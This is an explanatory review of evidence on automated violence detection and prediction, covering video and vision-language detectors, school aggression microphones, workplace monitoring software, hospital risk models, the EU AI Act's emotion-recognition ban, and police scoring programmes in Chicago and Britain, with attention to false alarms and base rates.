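Detectors trained on violence also lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar footage. In *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance*, Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on three collections of violent and harmless clips, including RWF-2000. Networks trained on only one collection correctly classified 79–99% of the clips held back from it for testing, but only 58–72% of clips from the other two. The networks that scored 99% on their own collection scored 63–70% on the others. These results are better than guessing but far too low for a system that monitors a school all day.

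Training on more varied data helped. Networks trained on two collections scored 67–79% on the third. The best network trained on all three scored 93.5% on new clips from the same collections, although only 83% on the RWF-2000 clips. A school's own footage would come from outside the training collections, so the 67–79% range is probably a better guide to how well a network would do there.

Dumitru and Spînu report a much better result. They trained their network on fights and normal clips from RWF-2000, plus vandalism videos they had collected, and tested it on 150 clips from UCF-Crime. It correctly labelled 41 of the 50 fights and raised no alarm on the 50 normal clips. Most of the incidents it missed were brief or distant.

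With only 50 normal clips, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6% of clips. RWF-2000 and UCF-Crime also both come largely from surveillance footage on YouTube, so they are more like each other than like footage from a particular school, and they may share some videos.

In *No Need For Real Anomaly*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a system without surveillance incidents. They used ordinary images and videos in which people had labelled the objects, and treated some of those objects as anomalies. The system, which combines a vision-language model with other networks, reached an AUC of 0.85 on ShanghaiTech. Detectors trained on other footage had averaged 0.42 on that set in Rashidi's audit, so at least one method can work on unfamiliar cameras. On UCF-Crime, Dai and Li's system had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the best system trained on that set's own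 videos.

Dai and colleagues also report an average precision of 91% on XD-Violence. Average precision is roughly the PPV averaged over all thresholds, so it would be far lower on a week of corridor footage, where violence is much rarer.

### Asking a vision-language model

General models can recognise many fights without special training. *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns*, a November 2026 paper, reports an AUC of 0.89 for one such model on UBI-Fights, a collection of fight videos. Two other 2026 studies counted such models' misses and false alarms, and found that the balance between the two kinds of error varied widely.

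*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on clips of one to three seconds. With a basic prompt and one-second clips from the ShanghaiTech collection, every alert was correct, but the model caught under 2% of the clips with unusual behaviour. Results improved a great deal when the prompt named the behaviours to look for, such as fighting. At best, the model caught 53% of the unusual clips, and 81% of its alerts were correct. Results on a second collection were worse. Larger and newer models may well do better, but a buyer would still need to test the exact model and prompt, because a few added words changed the results so much.

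In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) compared four free models of similar size on single frames from UCF-Crime. They marked which of 5,909 frames from 65 crime videos showed the crime. They also ran the models on 50 normal videos and asked about all 13 types of crime.

| Model | Crime frames flagged | Other frames in crime videos flagged | Frames in normal videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
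| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 0.07% |
| LLaVA | 41% | 18% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 17% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 42% |

InstructBLIP flags almost every frame, so it catches almost all the crime frames. Qwen2.5-VL is much more useful. It misses three-quarters of the crime frames, but a fight lasts for many frames and an alert needs only one. It flagged at least one frame in 87% of the fighting videos, though some of those frames may not have shown the fight.

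Qwen2.5-VL made far fewer errors on normal videos than on the quieter parts of crime videos, which suggests that its mistakes cluster around scenes that look tense or disorderly. It would therefore probably make fewer mistakes in a quiet corridor than in a crowded canteen. At one frame a second, a rate of 0.07% means that each question produces about 2.5 flagged frames an hour per camera. A guard with one camera could cope with that, but a school with 200 cameras would get about 500 an hour for each question before any smoothing or human review. The test used only 50 normal videos, and two of the researchers work for CY4GATE, a security company.

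### Aggression microphones in two schools

The reporters Kao and Gillum tested Sound Intelligence's detector on 40 students aged 15 to 18 at two high schools, one in New York and one in Connecticut. They mounted the microphones in the ceiling as the company advised, recorded the students, and played the recordings into the detector. ProPublica and Wired published the results in 2019.

In about two hours of group games such as Pictionary, the reporters saw no aggression, real or acted, but the detector triggered 565 times, or about once every 13 seconds. Screams and shouts caused 402 of these false alarms, loud discussion 75, laughter 43 and cheering 42.

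Pairs of students then acted out scenes of anger and fear in a smaller room, and human listeners judged which screams sounded convincingly aggressive.

| Sound in the pair sessions | Number | Share that triggered the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scream or shout | 65 | 46% |
| Other scream or shout | 50 | 34% |
| Laughter | 54 | 30% |
| Coughing | 11 | 36% |
| Singing | 16 | 19% |

The detector was only about 1.4 times as likely to flag an aggressive scream as another kind of scream. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector already missed more than half of the aggressive screams. It often ignored high-pitched shrieks, which is a serious weakness in a school because a terrified student may shriek. Sound Intelligence told the reporters that the device may not process the highest frequencies, and that shrieks may sound like the crying babies in its training data,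 which the company had labelled as not aggressive.

The test probably overstates how often the microphones would go off on a normal day, because Kao and Gillum chose a noisy activity. They say the rate is not representative. The aggressive screams were also acted, and real ones might be easier to detect. But laughter, coughing and shouted answers are ordinary sounds in a school. One student set off the detector with a cough from a chest cold, according to the main ProPublica story, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. At the time, hundreds of schools, hospitals, banks, shops and prisons used the product.

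Sound Intelligence accepted that the detector is imperfect but called it a valuable early warning when customers calibrate it properly and test it on site. That could be true in a place where people rarely raise their voices, such as a bank at night, but a school canteen is close to the worst place for the detector.

### Trials in stations and streets

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, tried video analysis software at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to September 2023. According to TfL's *Smart Stations*, engineers connected the software to the station's existing cameras, which were about 20 years old. Staff and specialists had chosen a long list of things for it to detect, from people on the track to litter.

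One alert in the list was "Arms raised, acts of aggression". Raised arms are easier to recognise than aggression, but they are only a rough substitute for it. People also raise their arms to wave, stretch or put on a coat, and much threatening behaviour involves no raised arms.

Station supervisors marked each alert as valid and needing action, valid but needing no action, or invalid. "Valid" meant that the software had correctly detected the behaviour in its specification, so an alert about someone stretching could count as valid even though nobody was aggressive. This is a sensible way to check a product against its specification, but it doesn't measure false alarms about violence. The system issued more than 44,000 alerts of all kinds, but that total doesn't measure how well it recognised aggression. Supervisors also couldn't mark fights that triggered no alert.

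The trial also exposed problems that don't arise in tests on stored clips. Some alerts failed to reach the staff because a graphics processor had stopped working, and the system went offline and detected nothing for several days because its SIM card had used up its data allowance. Supervisors on the night shift asked TfL to switch off every alert except the one for people on the track, because they felt they already knew who was in the station.

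German police have tried software aimed more directly at fights. In Mannheim, where a trial began in 2018, software from the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB represents people in police street-camera footage as stick figures and looks for movements such as punches and kicks. An officer in the control room then checks the scene and decides whether to send a patrol. In 2023, Hamburg's police tried the same software for three months on Hansaplatz, a square near the main railway station.

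In both cities the police ran the trial and judged the alerts. Officers are well placed to say whether an alert was worth sending a patrol, but they have a stake in the project.

France set up a more independent evaluation after a 2023 law allowed police and transport operators to try video analysis around the 2024 Paris Olympics. A committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior judge, reported in early 2025 that the software worked fairly well for detecting people entering forbidden areas, gave uneven results for crowd density, and did poorly at spotting abandoned objects or people who had fallen. On the national railway's cameras, the software raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 62% were false and only 21 were useful.

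Fights were not among the eight events that the French government allowed the software to detect, so the evaluation provides no direct evidence about them. The software did best when it had to detect whether someone had crossed a line that an operator had drawn on the image. It did worse when it had to interpret what people were doing, as it would have to do to recognise a fight.

### Faces and tiny head movements

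Some companies claim to recognise aggression before it shows in a person's behaviour. The best-known such product is Vibraimage, made by the Russian company Elsys. Security staff used it at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Vibraimage measures tiny movements of a person's head on video and converts them into scores for states such as aggression and stress. Elsys theorises that emotions affect the reflexes that keep the head balanced, and that these movements therefore reveal what a person feels.

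These claims have much weaker foundations than claims about fight detection. A developer who trains software on fights can at least check the labels, because viewers mostly agree on whether a clip shows a punch. Nobody can tell from a clip of a person standing in a queue how aggressive they feel, let alone what they will do next. The researcher James Wright studied Vibraimage and the publications behind it, and found little reliable evidence that it works. People connected with the company produced much of the supporting research.

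Software that detects anger from faces has a similar problem. In a 2019 review of the research, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. Software that detected every scowl would therefore miss most angry people and flag some who weren't angry.

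## What is known about systems that predict violence at work?

Most software that employers use to screen for violence also screens for data theft, fraud and harassment. *Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024) examines manuals and other company documents from two large suppliers, Microsoft and Forcepoint. Microsoft offers to scan email, chat, calls and meeting transcripts for threats, swearing, bribery and "workplace collusion". Employers can also train the software to find other kinds of message by supplying examples.

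Smaller companies advertise violence prevention more directly. CommSafe AI sells software meant to catch conflict at work before anyone gets hurt. Ascott (2022), in *This Anti-Bullying Software Flags Toxic Workplace Emails And DMs*, reports that nobody reads the messages until the software alerts a person. CommSafe AI's founder says it avoids the false positives of keyword searches, according to TechRepublic's *ML algorithm spots toxic emails and chats in real time*. Digital Health Insights' *Proofpoint launches AI agent for monitoring workplace communications in real time* (2025) describes a newer product that scans more than 80 channels, from which Proofpoint promises fewer false alerts. But keyword searches perform so poorly, as the half-million detections in Lawrence, Kansas, showed, that a product can improve on them and still be inaccurate.

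Some employers also buy reports in which software flags violent language in job applicants' public social media posts. The closest evidence on how well this works comes from Social Sentinel. Reporters found no serious threat in its 4,200 alerts about public posts.

### Unusual employees and dangerous ones

"Insider risk" software gives each employee a score, and part of that score usually measures how far the person has departed from their own routine. A simple version works like this. Suppose an employee opens an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number usually varies) of 10. If she opens 90 files one day, the software calculates

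(90 − 40) / 10 = 5

so she is five standard deviations above her average. The software does the same for her logins, web searches and door-badge records, combines the results, and ranks her against everyone else.

This calculation uses no information about violence. The employee may have started a new project or be gathering documents for a complaint about her boss. The score can also be too low. If a man has been abusive to colleagues for years, abuse is part of his routine and the software will not flag it as unusual.

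A company with 10,000 employees that investigated the most unusual 1% every month would have 1,200 alerts a year. At the national rate, someone would kill one of its workers about once in 33 years, and the killer might well be a robber or a customer. The company would therefore investigate about 40,000 alerts for each killing. Less serious violence is far more common, so some flagged employees will commit it, but this calculation gives no reason to expect them to do so more often than their colleagues.

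Suppliers try to improve their predictions by adding personnel records. Christl found that Microsoft suggests watching "disgruntled employees" who have had poor reviews or are about to lose their jobs. Forcepoint offers to assess whether employees are in financial distress. It also recommends watching for "internal activists", although activism has little to do with violence.

Some research supports the use of personnel records. In *Analyzing Incidents of Workplace Violence to Inform Incident Planning and Mitigation Strategies*, Cassidy, Gardner and colleagues (2018) studied 26 attacks on co-workers between 1986 and 2017 and drew up a list of warning signs from those cases and earlier research. The list includes conflict with a supervisor, serious debt and the loss of a partner. But they chose cases with many victims and plenty of public information, and did not compare the attackers with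 employees who had the same troubles but attacked nobody. Half of the attackers no longer worked for the employer when they attacked, so software that monitors current staff might have stopped monitoring them.

Cassidy and colleagues also noted a lack of technical tools designed to prevent workplace violence, and left testing monitoring software to future work. A single web search for independent accuracy tests of office products found none, but it was far from exhaustive and some may exist. Christl's study is the most detailed outside account used here, but it documents what the products can do, not how often they are right. Without a published PPV, an employer would have to run its own silent trial.

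### Predicting violence on psychiatric wards

Hospitals are a much better place to study prediction because staff record enough assaults to test a model properly. *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment* (Menger, Spruit and colleagues, 2019) cites research from 35 sites in which 14–20% of psychiatric inpatients committed at least one violent act during their stay.

Menger and colleagues tested whether software could find these patients from notes that doctors and nurses already write. They used notes from the four weeks before admission and the first 24 hours after it. One program turned each patient's notes into a list of numbers that represented the words and their context, and they trained a second to recognise which lists had come before violence. The system had to predict whether there would be at least one violent or threatening incident, including a verbal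 threat, in the rest of the patient's first four weeks.

Researchers trained one model at a university hospital in Utrecht and another at a general psychiatric hospital in Rotterdam, then tested each on the other hospital's data. The positive predictive values (PPVs) come from the study's counts.

| Tested in | Trained in | Base rate | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | Utrecht | 9.1% | 0.80 | 33% | 34% |
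| Rotterdam | Rotterdam | 7.6% | 0.76 | 34% | 34% |
| Utrecht | Rotterdam | 9.1% | 0.72 | 25% | 25% |
| Rotterdam | Utrecht | 7.6% | 0.64 | 13% | 13% |

At the site where it was developed, each model's alerts were right about one time in three, roughly four times the rate from flagging patients at random. In Rotterdam, the Utrecht model's alerts were right less than twice as often as random flags would be. Video models also lose accuracy in new buildings.

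Differences in vocabulary may be part of the reason. In Utrecht, the words most strongly linked to later violence included "colleague" and "door", while in Rotterdam they included "staff" and "office". The patients in Rotterdam were also 12 years older on average, and far more of them had addictions. The method also worked in Rotterdam when the model was trained on that hospital's own notes, doing nearly as well as Utrecht's model had in Utrecht. A hospital that buys a finished model should therefore ask whether the supplier will retrain it on local records.

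*The impact of machine learning in predicting risk of violence*, a 2022 review, found AUCs from 0.63 to 0.95 in eight studies of psychiatric patients, but concluded that the patients and methods differed too much for a fair comparison. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*, a 2025 study of patients with schizophrenia, argues that such models should prioritise sensitivity because a missed assault is worse than a false alarm. Whether that is true depends on how staff respond to alarms, as it does with school alerts.

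### A model for emergency departments

The strongest recent result comes from emergency departments, where violence is rarer. In *Predicting Agitation Events in the Emergency Department Through Artificial Intelligence*, Wong, Sapre and colleagues (2025) used records of about three million visits to nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. They trained a model on data from eight hospitals and tested it on the ninth, which belonged to the same network. The model uses 50 facts about each patient, including vital signs on arrival, earlier visits and whether staff had restrained or sedated them before.

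About 1% of visits involved what the study calls an agitation event, and the AUC at the ninth hospital was 0.94. The study reports results at several thresholds:

| Predicted risk that triggers an alert | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 30% |
| 20% | 31% | 53% |
| 50% | 21% | 90% |
| 98% | 17% | 100% |

At the lowest threshold, the likelihood ratio is about 45, ten times that of COMPAS. The ninth hospital had about 200 visits and two agitation events a day. At the lowest threshold, a hospital of that size would get about three alerts a day, one of them correct, and would miss just over half of the events. Many emergency departments could use a system with that performance. At the 50% threshold, the hospital would get an alert roughly every two days, and nine in ten alerts would be correct, but it would miss four in five events.

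One reason for caution is that the model predicts what staff will do, which is not quite the same as what the patient will do. An "agitation event" is an order for physical restraint because of violent behaviour, or for an injected sedative. In 65% of the events, staff ordered only a sedative. A patient who punched a nurse and left before staff ordered either would not be counted. If staff restrain some groups more readily than others who behave the same way, the model will learn that difference too.

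The results at the highest thresholds also look almost too good. Raising the threshold from 50% to 98% barely lowers the sensitivity, so the model assigns a probability of at least 98% to about one event in six, and those predictions are right 100% of the time after rounding. People are rarely that predictable. These may be patients whom staff have restrained on many earlier visits, or the records may include details that staff entered after the trouble began. Wong and colleagues removed variables that would give the answer away, such as the type of restraint, but they don't specify when during the visit the model makes its prediction. A live trial would settle this, because software running during the visit can't use later entries.

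Other models are harder to judge. *Interventions to Prevent Patient‐ and Visitor‐Perpetrated Violence Against Nurses*, a 2025 review, describes a model by Lee and colleagues that used data on 7,259 emergency patients and was 90% accurate. If 10% of those patients were violent, a model that flagged nobody would also have been 90% accurate.

### Six questions for a nurse

Many hospitals use a much simpler tool, the Brøset Violence Checklist. Staff record whether a patient is confused, irritable or boisterous, and whether the patient has made verbal threats, made physical threats or attacked objects. Each of these scores one point, and a total of three or more means a high risk of violence within the next 24 hours.

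Hvidhjelm and Holst (2025), in *Predictive Validity of the Brøset Violence Checklist in a Secured Institution*, cite a pooled AUC of 0.83 for the checklist from studies of psychiatric patients. Their study tested it on 102 offenders with intellectual disabilities in a secure Danish home. Staff completed 153,262 checks in two and a half years and recorded 1,325 severe incidents, about one for every 116 checks.

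The checklist's AUC was only 0.61. A score of three or more came before 16% of the incidents, and 11% of scores that high were followed by violence within a day. About three-quarters of the incidents came after a check that scored zero. The checklist did worst at night, when staff see little of the residents.

The 11% PPV is low mainly because severe violence on any given day was rare. The likelihood ratio behind it is about 13, three times that of COMPAS. Staff had also learned to step in when scores were high, so some apparent false alarms may have been incidents they prevented.

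The checklist did much better in *The predictive validity of the V-RISK-10 and BVC among involuntarily admitted patients*. A score of four or more flagged 83% of the patients who became violent within 24 hours of admission and 10% of those who did not. The researchers chose that cut-off using the same data, which inflates its measured accuracy. If 10% of such patients became violent in that time, 48% of the alerts would be correct. At the Danish home's base rate of 0.9%, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would make 7% of the alerts correct.

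The checklist needs no software or past records, but it takes staff time. If each check took one minute, the Danish staff spent about 1,000 hours a year on them, roughly half a full-time job. They also skipped 18% of the checks. A model that reads existing notes would save that time, but building, retraining and running it would cost money.

### Does using the checklist reduce assaults?

Researchers have tested the checklist by giving it to some wards and comparing them with others. Nobody seems to have tested office software this way. *Structured risk assessment and violence in acute psychiatric wards* (2008), a trial by Abderhalden and colleagues, involved 14 wards, some of which chose the checklist instead of accepting random assignment. Violent incidents fell by 41% and the use of coercive measures by 27% on wards that used the checklist, according to a later review, *Alternatives to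 the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation*.

The review also describes a 40-week Dutch trial by Sande, Nijman and colleagues, *Aggression and seclusion on acute psychiatric wards*, with 597 patients. Wards that used the checklist and other scales every day had fewer violent incidents than the comparison wards. But the trial included only four wards, so one very violent patient or a change of staff could account for much of the difference.

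A smaller study, Florisse and Delespaul's *Monitoring risk assessment on an acute psychiatric ward* (2020), followed one ward for 26 weeks before it began routine risk assessment and 26 weeks afterwards. Aggression did not fall, the average time in seclusion rose by more than ten hours, and nurses felt more stressed. The study had no comparison ward, so it can't show that the assessments caused the increases in seclusion and stress, but a high score could plausibly frighten staff into secluding a patient.

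Whenever a patient scored as high risk, staff on Abderhalden's wards had to consider how to prevent violence. That requirement may have mattered as much as the accuracy of the score. If so, a more accurate model that only adds a red flag to the patient's record could prevent less violence than the six questions did.

### The European ban on reading emotions

The European Union has banned one kind of violence prediction at work. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

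The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* limit the ban to conclusions drawn from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, gestures or way of typing. An employer may not infer anger from how someone hits the keys, but the ban doesn't stop software from inferring it from the words they type. The guidelines work through several cases:

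| Use | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Inferring from a student's voice or gestures that he is furious and about to become violent | Counts as emotion recognition |
| Tracking the anger of call-centre staff by voice | Banned |
| Tracking the anger of callers by voice | Allowed |
| Reading the mood of a team's video calls to prevent conflict | Banned |
| Recognising aggressive behaviour in a stadium crowd | Outside the ban, even if guards are in view |

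The ban also doesn't cover software that only detects a visible movement or a raised voice, as long as it doesn't infer an emotion. A camera that recognises a punch should therefore be lawful under this rule. Aggression microphones are harder to classify. A seller could say that its device only detects shouting, but if the seller claims it detects anger, a European school would probably need the safety exception to use it.

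The Commission reads that exception narrowly, as covering threats to life and health but not theft. The employer or school must show a specific need and check whether something less intrusive would work. General monitoring of stress or burnout doesn't qualify. The guidelines don't specify whether a school with frequent fights would qualify.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act's definition of emotion recognition mentions both emotions and intentions, while the ban mentions only emotions. Software that claims to predict violence without detecting anger might therefore fall outside the ban. The Commission thinks the ban covers both, but its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

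Most of the products described above remain lawful under this rule. It doesn't cover email scanning or insider-risk scores based on files and logins, which have less published evidence behind them than the hospital tools. The Act also bans using only a person's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime, but the Commission says this generally doesn't apply to companies protecting their own interests in the ordinary course of business. Data protection law still applies to all of these products.

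Emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover, such as tracking callers' anger, counts as "high-risk" and will have to meet stricter requirements. The EU has postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the July 2026 amendments. None of the main changes it lists affects the ban.

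## What happened when police scored people for future violence?

Police forces have records of past arrests, assaults and shootings, which most schools and employers lack. People in those records are much more likely than the general public to be involved in violence, so predictions about them start from a higher base rate. The police can also stop, search and arrest the people they score, so the effects of a prediction depend heavily on how officers use it.

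### The first Chicago list

In March 2013, Chicago's police sent district commanders the first version of the Strategic Subject List. It named 426 people whom the police considered, mostly on the basis of a computer model, to be at very high risk of being murdered. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), RAND's evaluation of the pilot, describes how the model worked.

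The model used just two facts about each person: how many people police had arrested with him who later became murder victims, and how many other murder victims police had arrested with one of his associates. It counted links from the past five years and gave recent ones more weight. For a few people with many links, it estimated a risk thousands of times that of the general public. The researchers suspected this was an artefact of the formula, and the developers capped the figure at 500 times.

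The police planned to give each district the names of its 20 highest scorers, plus everyone whose score was at the cap. Their operations centre then changed some of the names, so the 426 people on the final list weren't exactly the highest scorers. Almost all of them were men, and they had an average of 19 earlier arrests.

The model didn't separate likely victims from likely attackers, and commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the list. RAND's researchers observed 48 presentations in which commanders reported on crime in their areas, and commanders never mentioned the list in 69% of them. In most districts, the only response was to tell officers to contact the people on the list.

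### What the RAND evaluation found

The police wouldn't choose names at random, so Saunders and colleagues had to build a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a murder victim but weren't on the list. Some of these people scored as high as people on the list, because the list also depended on the district quotas and the changes made by hand. The researchers gave the most weight to those who closely resembled the listed people in age, arrests and earlier police contact, then adjusted for the remaining differences.

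The table shows the results after a year. The ranges follow from the standard errors in the paper.

| Outcome | Odds for listed people, relative to the comparison group | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37–1.7 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28–3.9 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.2–6.7 |
| Arrested for a murder | 1.57 | 0.64–3.9 |

The evaluation found no evidence that the list protected anyone, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out either a fall of more than half in shootings of listed people or a substantial rise. After the list came out, the city as a whole had about four fewer murders a month. The researchers found a similar fall when they set the list's start date to any of the six months before, so the decline had begun earlier.

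The increase in arrests for shootings is based on nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group. Chicago's police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for suspects. That would explain why people on the list were arrested more often even if they didn't commit more shootings, and it may have helped solve some crimes. The researchers couldn't confirm this explanation because the police data gave no shooting date for four of the nine arrests. With so few arrests, the difference could also be due to chance.

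Three of the 426 people on the list (0.7%) were murdered that year, compared with 0.4% of the other people with links to a victim and 0.003% of residents with no criminal record. People on the list were therefore at much higher risk, but 423 of them weren't murdered that year, and 402 of the city's 405 murder victims weren't on the list.

According to Fortune (2016), Hollywood later blamed the failure more on how the police ran the programme than on the idea of prediction. He has a point, since the police offered most of these people nothing that could have kept them safer. But even a perfect programme could have saved the lives of only three people on the list that year.

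### From 426 people to 399,412

The developers, at the Illinois Institute of Technology, kept changing the model. They told RAND that in a later version, 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a very good result, but involvement could mean being arrested as a suspect as well as being a victim, so officers who used the list to find suspects could have made the model look more accurate.

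Nobody outside the project checked versions 2 to 5, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated them. When RAND published its study of version 1, the police announced that they were already using version 5.

By then the list had changed to cover everyone with at least one arrest in the previous four years, whether or not the arrest was for violence. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, equivalent to about one in seven of the city's residents. The list could include a driver arrested for speeding, but it left out gunshot victims with no arrests because the police had no identification numbers for them.

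Version 5 used eight facts about a person:

- the number of times he had been a shooting victim
- the number of times he had been a victim of serious assault
- his age at his latest arrest
- arrests for violence
- arrests for illegally carrying or using a weapon
- arrests for drugs
- gang affiliation
- whether his involvement in crime was rising or falling

Its successor no longer used drugs and gangs as factors. The arrest counts included arrests where prosecutors later dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person.

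The inspector general's office called the scores unreliable, mainly because the police didn't update them between August 2016 and January 2019. A man who had stayed out of trouble kept his old score, and someone first arrested in 2017 had none. A small share of records contained obvious errors, such as crimes dated after the person's death.

Every sworn officer could see the scores, and from March 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports. Police orders allowed commanders to use the scores when choosing repeat offenders for tougher prosecution, although some senior staff thought they were only for deciding whom to warn and refer to social services. Prosecutors, the sheriff's office and the mayor's office sometimes received scores too, although police staff had told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. In the police's own data, 16% of people with a score were confirmed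 gang members, while one commander guessed that 95% were members or associates.

The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, after $3.8 million in federal grants had gone into it. Three months earlier, they still hadn't received a copy of the model from its developers.

### Predicting who will be shot

The strongest favourable result also comes from Chicago's police records, through the shooting-victim model that Education Next described. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues built and tested the model, and they explain their methods in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), which the *Review of Economics and Statistics* published in 2026.

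The researchers scored only people with at least one arrest, or at least two reports of being a crime victim, in the previous 50 months. For each person they compiled 1,411 facts, including the person's own arrests and injuries and those of people linked to them through earlier crimes. A machine-learning program combined hundreds of simple decision rules to estimate each person's chance of being shot in the next 18 months. The researchers trained the program on data from earlier years and tested it on 327,181 people over the 18 months from April 2018, using only information available before that period began.

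| Group | People | Shooting victims within 18 months | Share of group | Share of all victims in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk | 500 | 83 | 16.6% | 2.0% |
| Highest predicted risk, larger group | 4,244 | 486 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Everyone scored | 327,181 | 2,827 | 0.9% | 67% |
| Whole city | 2.7 million | 4,244 | 0.2% | 100% |

Among the people it scored, the model put 2.9% of the victims and 0.13% of everyone else in the top 500. That is a likelihood ratio of about 23, compared with 4.3 for COMPAS's "high risk" label for violence. The ratio would need to be about 115 for half of the alerts to be right at this base rate. A third of all victims had too little recent contact with the police to get a score.

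Simpler models did nearly as well. The machine-learning model found 486 of the victims in its top 4,244, while a standard linear model using the same 1,411 facts found 443 and a linear model using only ten facts found 419. A city that wanted to explain its predictions to residents could therefore use the ten-fact model and find about 14% fewer victims.

Heller and colleagues also checked calibration, or whether predicted risks matched actual rates. Predictions for Black people were higher on average but closely matched actual rates across the range of risk. For Hispanic people, the model somewhat overestimated the highest risks. Calibration doesn't guarantee that the model ranks individuals fairly within each group, and it doesn't cover people without a score. The model could score 78% of Black male victims but half or fewer of the victims in other groups, and the 4,244 people it ranked highest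 included almost no women.

### Why victims are easier to predict than attackers

The base rate is part of the explanation. About one in 115 of the people scored became a shooting victim within 18 months. The chance that a random student will attack a school is much lower, at most about one in a million. If a system with a likelihood ratio of 23 scored every student, about one alert in 44,000 would be correct.

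A model also needs examples to learn from. Chicago had 4,244 shooting victims in 18 months, whereas school attacks provide very few examples. The risk of being shot in Chicago also tends to depend on things found in police records, such as recent arrests and earlier shootings among associates, but a school attacker may have no police record.

Victims are also much easier to count than attackers. Hospitals in Illinois must report gunshot wounds, so the police learn about most of them. But in the early 2010s, Chicago police made an arrest in under half of murders and fewer than one in ten non-fatal shootings. A model trained on those arrests would partly predict who gets arrested, and nobody could check its predictions against the shooters the police never found.

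Heller and colleagues recommend using their model to offer social services, but not to direct policing. Their results don't show that likely victims are likely shooters. Of the 500 people at highest risk, 417 weren't shot, and offering them a job and counselling wastes some money but probably does them no harm. The offer needs to be made carefully, because rivals or neighbours could draw conclusions from it. The researchers estimate that a programme that halved the group's risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person, based on a standard estimate of what each gunshot injury costs society.

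It is not yet certain that any such programme exists. The best evidence comes from READI Chicago, which offered men an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy. A closely related model picked some of the men, and outreach workers and prison staff picked the others. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* reports a randomised trial with 2,456 men, 55% of whom started the programme when offered it. Among those not offered it, there were 11 shooting and murder victimisations per 100 men over 20 months, so both methods of selection found men in real danger.

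According to the University of Chicago Crime Lab (2023), the programme didn't lower every form of violence, though it may have reduced arrests for shootings and murders. Men whom outreach workers had referred clearly had fewer arrests and injuries. Heller and colleagues add that this improvement came entirely from the referred men whom the model also rated as high risk. That suggests that the model and the outreach workers drew on different information, and that a city should use both.

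*A Rule-Based Model for Victim Prediction* (Ozer, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) reports that another victim model's scores identified 25.8% of future shooting victims, compared with 13% for a list from a programme that warns people at high risk and offers them help. These figures measure sensitivity, which a longer list will raise even if it is no more accurate, so a buyer would also have to ask how many people each list contained.

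### Three British projects

A British system called Most Serious Violence was designed for the harder task of predicting a person's first serious offence with a gun or knife. West Midlands Police (2019) told its ethics committee that the model could produce a risk score for everyone known to the police, for use as "supplementary intelligence". The model used data from four police forces.

In 2020, the developers found an error in the model's training data. Wired reported that they had earlier claimed up to 75% of the people flagged would go on to offend. The corrected figure was 14–19% for the West Midlands and 9–18% for West Yorkshire. The ethics committee advised against continuing with the model in that form, and no force ever used it in operations.

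A PPV of 14–19% is similar to that for Heller and colleagues' top 500, and it isn't bad for a rare crime. But it means that at least four in five of the people flagged as future gun or knife offenders would have been false alarms, and the police would have had no recent serious offence to justify an intervention. Checking the system was also valuable, because the developers discovered before any officer had acted on a score that the claimed accuracy was about four times too high.

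The same force has reported other negative results. Its data lab tested whether reports of community tension could predict local violence and concluded that they couldn't with any meaningful accuracy (West Midlands Police Ethics Committee, 2020). West Midlands Police's *Serious Violence Precursors* (2023) describes a later project to find the events that tend to come before a person's involvement in serious violence outside the home.

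The Ministry of Justice has also studied whether official records can predict killings. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, revealed the project in April 2025 after obtaining documents through freedom of information requests. The ministry first called it the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed it "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". Statewatch said that Greater Manchester Police had shared records on 100,000 to 500,000 people, and that the planned data covered mental health, addiction and self-harm. The ministry said the project was purely for research, used only data on people with at least one conviction, and aimed to improve existing assessments of people on probation.

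England and Wales have between 500 and 600 homicides a year. Even if such a dataset of half a million people included every killer that year, the base rate would be about one in 900. A tool would then need a likelihood ratio of around 900 for half of its alerts to be right. Better data could still improve the ranking of people on probation, which is a more modest aim than predicting murder.

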